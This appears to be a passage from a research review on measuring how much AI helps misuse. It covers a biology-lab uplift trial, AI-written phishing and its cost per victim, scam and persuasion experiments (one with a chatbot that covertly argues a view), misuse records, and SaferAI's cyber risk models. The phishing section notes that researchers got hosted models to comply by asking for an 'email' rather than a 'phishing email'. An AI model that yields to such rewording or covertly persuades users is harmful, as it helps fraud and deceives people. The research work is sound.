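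In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a different account in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They compared the requests with participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose choices could have worked. If only those 29 are counted, the success rate for the hands-on step rises to 41% (12 of 29).

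Rodriguez and colleagues have good reasons to say only that the rate *could* be as high as 41%. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with the right choice. And because the new count uses each person's last attempt, it may misclassify as a failure of choice someone who chose correctly, made a mistake by hand and then switched to a wrong combination.

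Even so, the recount weakens the claim that the novices' main problem was a lack of manual skill. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or roughly a third of the AI group, would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This is a generous estimate, but it shows how much difference better advice might have made. Better advice would not have raised completion of the whole workflow by as much, because participants also had to produce the virus.

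The recount explains failures within the AI group but does not measure uplift. To learn whether the models did worse than web searches at this step, researchers would need the same count for the internet-only group, in which 18% completed the task.

### Putting old questions to new models

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the 2025 models made. The older models performed much worse than the newer ones on poorly written prompts, which matters because novices often don't know which details to include.

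Researchers can make this kind of comparison by giving a newer model the questions that participants asked in the original trial and having someone who knows the right answers grade the replies. The method needs no new participants or laboratory time, so researchers can repeat it whenever a new model appears, including an open-weight one. It also uses questions novices asked, while most benchmarks use questions experts wrote in technical language.

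A replay becomes less realistic after the first answer, because a participant who received better advice in 2025 would have asked something different next. The replay also can't show whether the person would have followed the advice or had the skill to carry it out. If researchers pick only the questions that the old models got wrong, almost any model will look better on them, including the old models on a second try. A fair test would also include questions that the old models answered correctly, and would put every question to the new models and, again, to the old ones.

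Better answers to these questions also don't mean that 2026 models can plan a whole experiment. The highest overall score on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for molecular cloning, is GPT-6 Astra's 30.6%. The model rarely lacked basic knowledge but more often missed checks that an experienced biologist would routinely make. Given ten attempts at each of 50 planning tasks, it solved 36 at least once, but a novice would still have to recognize which plan was right. The trial's cloning task was simpler than real cloning work, so a model could avoid the mistakes models made in 2025 and still fail many of these harder tasks.

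These findings suggest that a repeat of the trial with current models would show more uplift than the original, though perhaps not much more. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected a small change, predicting a median success rate with AI of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The recount, which came after those predictions, gives a reason to expect faster improvement.

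### Novices or experts

Some critics object that Active Site studied novices, when past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from an American biodefense researcher. People with training know what to ask a model and can spot many of its mistakes, so they are likely to benefit from a better model before novices do. If developers wait for novices to succeed, they may learn of the danger long after experts have begun to get serious help.

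The trial's researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but hardly any participants had much experience, so the trial can't resolve this objection.

There was still good reason to start with novices. Righetti writes that their ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement. Superforecasters expected 8% of the internet-only group to finish, while virologists expected 30%. Without an agreed baseline, a 20% success rate with AI could have looked like a dangerous increase to the superforecasters and a disappointing result to the virologists. Researchers can now compare later trials with a measured rate of about 7%, provided they use similar tasks and repeat the trial often enough to keep up with the models.

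Novices also far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same small share of each group wants to cause a catastrophe. Experts would be the greater danger only if each was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That may well be true today, when a novice's chance of completing a real attack is probably close to zero. But a model that raised that chance even slightly could make novices the greater danger, so neither group should be ignored.

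Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Righetti notes that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure, and that the work needs stricter oversight. Experts also vary more than novices do, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. But the tasks would have to be equally hard, and experts who used AI first might apply what they learned to the second task. Active Site has suggested extending its method to people such as PhD students, who have laboratory skills and are easier to recruit than senior scientists.

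## AI against human work in phishing, persuasion and real attacks

Fraud and propaganda are easier to study than biological weapons because people already do both every day. Researchers can compare an AI model's work directly with that of the people it might replace, and can measure something much closer to the real outcome. For example, they can send a harmless phishing email and count the clicks, or ask people for their opinion before and after they read an argument. Participants can usually consent, though researchers often have to hide part of the purpose. As with fake sexual images, there are also plenty of real cases to check the experiments against.

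Most of these experiments compare AI alone with people alone, so they say more about replacing skilled people than about uplift.

### Phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. The 101 participants, mostly from universities, had signed up for targeted marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails by AI each got 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

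With about 25 people per group, the true difference between AI and the experts could be up to 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The result shows that AI could compete with a good email aimed at students and researchers in general, but it doesn't show that AI could match an expert who studied each target.

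Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) made that second comparison in a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Staff could not opt out, but their elected council had approved the training, and everyone was warned beforehand.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
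|---|---|---|
| Personalized by an expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI-personalized emails because it divides by emails sent in that row and by emails delivered in the others.)

The expert, a senior phishing researcher, spent seven minutes on each person and did more than twice as well as the AI. Only 99 people received the expert's emails, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval, about 17%, is well above the AI's rate. The AI was far from the best available, because the researchers used small open-weight models on a single graphics card to imitate an attacker who wants to avoid notice. A stronger model would probably have done better.

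The study's headline estimate, that AI personalization almost triples the click rate, is too high. The researchers could personalize emails only for people with public information online, but most of the generic emails went to people with no such information, who clicked less often. Among people with public information, roughly 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the generic human one. Compared with those rates, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2.

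More information about a person did not help the AI. People with the most public information about them clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used fewer specific details when they had more material to choose from. Well-known academics may also be warier of strangers' invitations.

AI and human writing seem about equally effective for generic messages. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing* found almost no difference, and *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about emails that appear to come from inside the recipient's organization.

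### Cost per successful deception

Click rates leave out cost, which affects how many emails an attacker can send. A measure that includes both is

cost per success = cost per email ÷ (share who click × share of clicks that lead to a payment).

The AI emails in the German experiment cost about $0.03 each. The expert's seven minutes would cost $4.03 at the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, or $0.64 at their figure for Russian wages. Nobody has good figures for how many clicks lead to a payment, so Heiding and colleagues use a 2.35% rate from legitimate online marketing. They put the average payment at $136.

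| | Expert, US wage | Expert, Russian wage | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $4.03 | $0.64 | $0.03 |
| Clicks per email sent | 24% | 24% | 10% |
| Cost per click | $16.80 | $2.66 | $0.30 |
| Cost per successful deception | $715 | $113 | $13 |

On these figures, the expert would lose money at US wages and make $23 per success at Russian wages, while the AI would make $123. The AI emails would still cost less per click than the expert's even if only slightly more than 1% of recipients clicked on them. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the 2.35% figure, but the ratio between the costs does not, as long as clicks on both kinds of email are equally likely to lead to a payment.

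The comparison changes if the attacker would otherwise have sent generic emails. These cost almost nothing to write because one text can go to thousands of people. AI personalization therefore gets more clicks from the same list but does not lower the cost per click. Among 10,000 people with public information, a generic human-written email would get about 500 clicks and AI-personalized emails about 1,000. The attacker would pay $300 for the additional 500 clicks, or 60 cents each.

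Heiding and colleagues estimate that the system also costs about $16,000 to build, which an attacker with the profits in this example would recover after roughly 56,000 emails. Their own break-even estimate is more favorable to AI, partly because they assume a 54% click rate. They also conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they count 30 minutes of expert work for every recipient, even though the whole group received the same expert-written email.

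### Scams that take weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal spends weeks or months gaining a victim's trust before suggesting a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. The operations already used language models widely, for example for translation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or kept conversations going, often by pasting from scripts. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

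The researchers then had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI agent. The participants believed both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner. With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The experiment also covered only the trust-building stage, so it gives no evidence that an AI could persuade anyone to hand over their savings.

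These scams were a huge business before language models, and most would continue without AI, but AI could still change their scale. The gangs now have to house, guard and feed their workers, and compounds full of people attract police raids. Replacing most of the staff with software would remove much of that cost and risk. It might also reduce the demand for forced labor while increasing the number of people who lose their savings.

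### Persuasion by AI and by people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their ratings 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% larger effect. With GPT-4.5, the effect of a conversation was 52% larger than that of a message. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

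The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and the most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The researchers conclude that people with few resources could build persuasive systems outside the developers' safeguards. But the model that picked the replies was a customized GPT-4o running on OpenAI's service, so someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI entirely would have to train a replacement.

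*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
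| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The debaters then spent about eight hours practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but this did not clearly help.

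The AI's advantage came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. So the AI's arguments were probably not much better than a good debater's, but people got far more of them. A campaign without AI might narrow the gap by giving its staff prepared text to paste, as the scam compounds do.

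In another test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, but they had to type, so the test doesn't show how AI would compare with them in person.

Changing opinions and getting people to act may require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, report that a short AI conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The strategy that changed opinions most was the least effective at producing signatures. Across strategies and models, they found no correlation between the two effects, but they had only 15 conditions in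 the first study and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Neither study included human persuaders, so the results show that AI can get people to act, but not that it does so better than a human volunteer.

### When nobody pays people to listen

Participants in all these persuasion experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. A real campaign must first get people's attention, which can be the expensive part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements, in experiments with 10,417 people. The two were about equally persuasive. After including the cost of reaching voters, the researchers estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with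 $100 for a traditional campaign.

That is a much smaller saving than in phishing, and the traditional campaign was far easier to expand. The result is consistent with AI beating the debaters, because the two comparisons use different baselines. Few campaigns hire champion debaters to message strangers, so the advertisement is the more realistic baseline for a campaign deciding how to spend its money.

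*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. It gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, that group's views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single open conversation on the subject shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be zero.

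After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The low exposure explains only part of the result. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, which suggests that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long argument.

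Small effects can matter if they reach enough people. If both estimates are right, covert persuasion aimed at a million users would change about 10,000 answers, as many as open conversations with about 48,000 people would. A company with hundreds of millions of users could in principle reach a million of them more easily than it could hold open conversations with 48,000. But it would risk losing users, because participants noticed the bias and became less willing to keep using the chatbot.

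The effects also fade. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, and the human persuaders' average effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. An election campaign can avoid much of this loss by persuading people in the final days before the vote, and a fraudster only needs the effect to last until the victim pays.

Scammers also depend less on the subject coming up by chance, because they start the conversation themselves. A victim who thinks they have found a partner will stay engaged for weeks without being paid. The weak result for covert political persuasion is therefore poor evidence that AI scams would fail.

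### Records of real attacks and fraud

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count complaints that mention AI. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, there were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the million complaints the bureau received and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI warned these figures could be too low. Someone who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. Undercounting is probably worst for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, and which cost $3 billion in 2025 according to the FBI. The count may also include scams that didn't use AI, for example if the scammer was selling a fake AI investment product.

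The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. This may only be because investment scammers use AI more than other scammers, or because their victims mention it more. Investment scams tend to cost each victim far more than other frauds, and they made up 71% of AI-related losses, compared with 41% of all losses. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal.

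Total losses rose by 26% in a year, or about $4.3 billion. AI-related losses would account for only about a fifth of that increase, even if criminals could not have stolen any of that money without AI. The true share could be larger if many victims never realized that AI was involved.

AI developers can see how attackers use their models. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A summary by Aesop Academy (2026), a training provider, reports that 67% had used AI to write malware or otherwise prepare an attack. The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% over the year.

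These percentages describe only some of the people Anthropic caught. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes the company as saying that it had banned more accounts but analyzed only those with enough detail. Long, elaborate operations leave more detail than a few clumsy requests, so the sample probably overrepresents serious attackers. Anthropic has since adjusted its automated checks to look for the highest-risk users, so its next analysis could show more of them even if their real number stays the same.

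### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The security news site CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organizations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

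The cases support that conclusion to different degrees. Russian spies would almost certainly have attacked some of those organizations without AI, and ShinyHunters was stealing company data by 2020. For both groups, the open question is how much AI increased the scale of their attacks. The figure of more than 20 targets is hard to interpret without knowing how many a similar team would have reached without a model. The undergraduates are more likely to have been unable to do the work without AI. Still, talented students wrote such tools long before language models, so testing this would require knowing what these students could do on their own.

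A record of successful attacks also leaves out the people who asked a model for help and failed. If only one in a thousand unskilled users succeeds, a report on the successes alone will make the model look like a reliable substitute for skill.

Nobody can run a randomized trial on criminals, but investigators could make weaker comparisons. They could compare the number and difficulty of a known group's attacks before and after it began using a model. They could also track the group's attacks after a developer bans it. If the attacks stop or slow down, the model was probably important. If they continue at the same pace, the group either didn't need AI or switched to another model, and no developer would have a record of its use if that model was open-weight.

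The same gap may explain a conflict between the experiments and the records. Experiments give good reason to expect more AI-written phishing, since it is cheap and works. Yet Aesop Academy reports that in Anthropic's data, AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6% while the use of AI to explore systems that attackers had already entered rose by 8.9%. Attackers may have moved on to harder tasks as the models improved, which would fit recent results on simulated company networks. But phishing is also the easiest task to do where a model's developer can't see it. The German experiment needed only small models on one graphics card, and Heiding and colleagues got hosted models to cooperate by asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email". Email providers see the messages whichever model wrote them, so their data would be a better guide to whether AI phishing is declining.

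## Estimating both routes with risk models

An experiment can measure how often a phishing email works, but not how many more criminals will send one because AI has made it cheap. To account for both effects, assessors can build a risk model. They break a harmful scenario into steps, estimate each step with and without AI, and compare the total harm. The simplest way to calculate each total is attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

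Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year without AI and 1% succeed, which gives one expected success. With AI, they make 300 attempts and 1.5% succeed, which gives 4.5 expected successes. If every success does the same damage, expected harm is 4.5 times as high. Researchers running a trial of success rates would find only the 1.5-fold rise in the success rate, because they decide how many people attempt the task and so can't observe the threefold rise in attempts.

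For the number of attempts and the harm per success, modelers mostly rely on crime records and expert judgment.

### Building a scenario

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI published a detailed version of this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, presents it as one of two main approaches in a field with few publications.

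Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI chose nine of the 560 possible combinations, mainly ones that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. They range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state spying on another government. Choosing common attacks makes the baseline easier to estimate, but it can leave out attacks that only AI makes possible. SaferAI accepts this bias because it is looking about a year ahead and expects new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over that period.

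The modelers split the yearly number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, since AI might draw in new criminals or speed up existing ones. They then divide the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' aims. They include a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and show where AI helps most, but a long list of them can miss alternative paths that an expert would have allowed for in a single broad estimate.

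To set the non-AI baseline, the modelers look for base rates (how often something has happened in the past) and add case studies and reports from police and security companies. A cybersecurity expert reviews each scenario. The records are incomplete because attackers seldom publicize their failures and victims often keep quiet. For the first stage of one scenario, the modelers found no usable figure for how often attackers get in, so they estimated 60%, with a plausible range of 25% to 90%.

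They connect these estimates in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities affect others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks because they can combine many kinds of evidence about AI systems and the world. In SaferAI's version, arrows run from an AI system's test scores to the number of attackers, the attempts they make, their chance of completing each stage and the damage they do.

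If an attacker must complete every stage, the overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. Alternatives need a different rule. If an attacker can try two independent ways in, each with a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. It stays at 40% if trying one rules out the other.

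### Turning test scores into probabilities

Nobody has measured how often a ransomware gang succeeds with a particular AI model, so the modelers start from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The modelers rank the tasks by difficulty and choose five from each set. They then ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably do, and to estimate how likely this attacker would be to complete this stage with the system's help.

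SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered such questions for one scenario. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates in all. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their disagreements and answered again, a procedure called a Delphi study. The study took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the modelers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds.

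Some of the links between tests and crimes are weak. The modelers link the size of a ransom to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an AI system could help lock a victim's files. They admit that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to several of the scenarios.

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total harm. Using one expert per run preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single number.

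### Ransomware against small firms

In the scenario that the human experts assessed, ten criminal groups of about ten people each break into small and medium-sized firms, steal data, lock the files and demand money. Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI each group makes 200 attempts a year. The attack has nine uncertain stages, each with a chance of success between 50% and 90%, and multiplying these gives an attempt a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall. The 2,000 attempts therefore produce 128 successes a year. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total is about $102 million a year.

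Most of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovery. The remaining $165,000 is the average ransom, counting victims who pay nothing. To get that figure, the modelers took an average payment of $106,000 from a survey of smaller firms, treated it as a median, and used a ratio from an earlier survey to scale it up to a mean of $550,000. They then assumed that 30% of victims pay, although the share was 56% in another survey. Each choice is defensible, but together they show that a "historical" baseline can depend heavily on judgment.

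The paper gives full AI-assisted figures only from the simulated experts. In the table, their most likely values are multiplied in the same way as the baseline values, and the harm figures allow for victims who don't pay.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that can do every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
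| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected harm per year | $102 million | about $258 million | about $590 million |

On this calculation, the AI of late 2025 makes expected harm about 2.5 times as high. A trial that measured only the chance of success would have given a factor of 1.7. The middle column is already out of date, because it assumes an AI system that can do 55% of the Cybench tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was about 93% by July 2026.

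The simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million for the AI of late 2025, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. The baseline is a simple product of best guesses, so it measures something different, and the close match does not show that AI adds nothing. The simulated totals run from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, and their average is far above the most likely value.

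Human experts expected AI to increase the risk much more than the simulated experts did, and the gap sometimes exceeded a factor of ten. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the stages of the attack but disagreed about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The $258 million figure could therefore be far too low.

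Two of the simulated experts' results are hard to believe. In their estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off some of the highest values and reduced the average even where AI made little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and these two results support that advice.

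### Three false estimates

SaferAI tested its review process by planting errors. The modelers gave one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probability estimates, after changing three of the estimates and the written reasons for them. They warned the expert that some values might be false but did not say which ones or how many.

| Stage | Original | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
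| Running hostile software | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Gathering the data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concludes that each response was closer to the original than to the false value. That is clear for the first and third responses, but the second, "a little high", could mean 85%, which is closer to the false value.

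The reviewer detected all three false values, but at 95% confidence the true detection rate could be as low as about 30%, and one person's responses are weak evidence about other reviewers. The warning probably made this reviewer more suspicious than usual. The published record also omits the reviewer's comments on the nine genuine estimates, so readers can't tell how often the reviewer objected to those. A better test would use several reviewers, give some of them no false values, and include smaller errors.

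Checking individual steps is still worthwhile because errors can partly cancel out in the total. In the ransomware scenario, these three false values would have changed the overall chance of success from 6.4% to 3.9%. Someone who saw only the total might have found either number plausible.

Reviewers can catch an estimate that other experts would reject, but not an error that the whole profession shares. To find shared errors, modelers need to compare predictions with events. SaferAI had not yet done this when it published its summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, but it hopes to register predictions before uplift trials report their results. One of its models also predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, and security companies should be able to see such a rise. The model is probably wrong if the rise doesn't appear, but if it does,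 AI may not be the only cause, since criminals' methods and the law's response change at the same time.

SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers by citing the example of nuclear power. In 1975, American regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators withdrew their support for parts of it in 1979. Yet the study had correctly identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults. Writing the assumptions down also let other engineers correct them. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI risk models, because reactor engineers had failure records for many individual parts.

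### Catastrophes with few precedents

Base rates are least informative for the worst harms. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, its true annual rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%, at 95% confidence. An AI model that triples the risk could add anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points a year. More detailed modeling of the AI route would not narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty is in the baseline.

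Even for common crimes, the total harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues, who apply SaferAI's approach to developers' safety rules, start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure.

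Their cybercrime model multiplies the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the AI system. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's service, below 1 for stricter access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. For a system that can sometimes carry out a whole simulated network attack, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. If the true baseline were $100 billion, the limit would be about 7.5%. The authors chose many of the inputs themselves, including the release factors, and present the percentages as illustrations.

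Rare, extreme events can also dominate the average harm per success. If 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $11 million. Experts who think about a typical attack will miss most of that harm. SaferAI says its method probably underestimates such risks and recommends modeling them separately.

### When experts disagree

The human experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about quantities without an upper limit, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

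In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly about the total damage. Experts can then allow for things the model leaves out, such as governments stepping in when losses mount. If experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the modelers' choice of structure hides that disagreement.

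SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that some older research supports breaking estimates into parts. Experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. A detailed model also shows which stage contributes most to the risk, so defenders know where to spend money. But the modelers concede that they don't know whether combining better narrow estimates produces a better total, and they would like to try both methods.

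Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used the more direct approach for a rare event, asking experts to estimate the risk from worms (programs that spread from computer to computer on their own) with and without a particular AI capability widely available. With the capability widely available, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk most.

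Asking the same experts to estimate both the parts and the total would help check either method. If their total differs by a factor of ten from the total calculated from their parts, the modelers have probably left out something the experts consider important, or the experts have not thought through what their own estimates imply.

### Steps that affect one another

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose an attack has two stages, and half the firms have weak defenses and half have strong ones. An attacker completes each stage 90% of the time at weak firms and 10% of the time at strong firms. The average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true rate is 41%, because attackers who get past the first stage are mostly inside weak firms, where the second stage is also easy.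 SaferAI therefore asks experts to assume that the attacker has completed the previous stage. This works if the experts picture the firms where attackers have got that far, instead of an average firm.

The main quantities also affect one another. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it, and the critic thought this effect could be very large. Rising losses also lead firms to improve their defenses. SaferAI's models treat the main quantities as independent once the AI system's ability is fixed, which tends to understate the added risk. They also hold defenses constant, which tends to overstate it.

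The modelers agree that this is a serious weakness. They could add the connections mathematically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each one, and poor estimates might make the model worse. They justify assuming that defenses stay constant by arguing that attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders do. That assumption may be reasonable for a small firm over one year, but it is a poor one for a longer forecast.

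### AI in the historical data

Some of the records behind the "non-AI" baseline date from 2024 and 2025, when criminals were already using language models. Suppose an attack would cause $80 million of harm a year without AI, early AI use has raised that to $100 million, and a newer system raises it to $200 million. A modeler who uses $100 million as the non-AI baseline will report that AI doubled the harm, when AI actually multiplied it by 2.5.

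Murray and colleagues reply that most of their data are older and that early AI systems were too weak to matter much. In May 2024, GPT-4o could complete only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. But a model can fail nearly every hacking puzzle and still write good phishing emails or translate a ransom demand. The distortion is probably modest for the ransomware scenario, where attackers break in through software flaws, and larger for scams that depend on writing. Anterola and colleagues have the same problem because their non-AI baseline is a damage estimate from early 2026.

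### When there is no route without AI

Some baselines are zero. For example, amateur hackers do not currently sabotage uranium plants, so modelers have no past attempts to scale up when they estimate the risk from AI-assisted amateurs. Murray and colleagues point out that the modelers would have to choose the absolute numbers of attackers and attempts themselves, which is much harder than estimating a percentage change.

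Loss of control is a more extreme case because it cannot happen without AI, so its marginal risk against a non-AI baseline equals its absolute risk. An assessor could still compare two AI systems, or the same system with and without a safeguard, but would need another way to estimate the event's absolute likelihood. In its methodology paper, SaferAI expects the general approach to extend to loss of control, since the event still has steps and a measurable harm. In the later exchange with the critic, the modelers said they were pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

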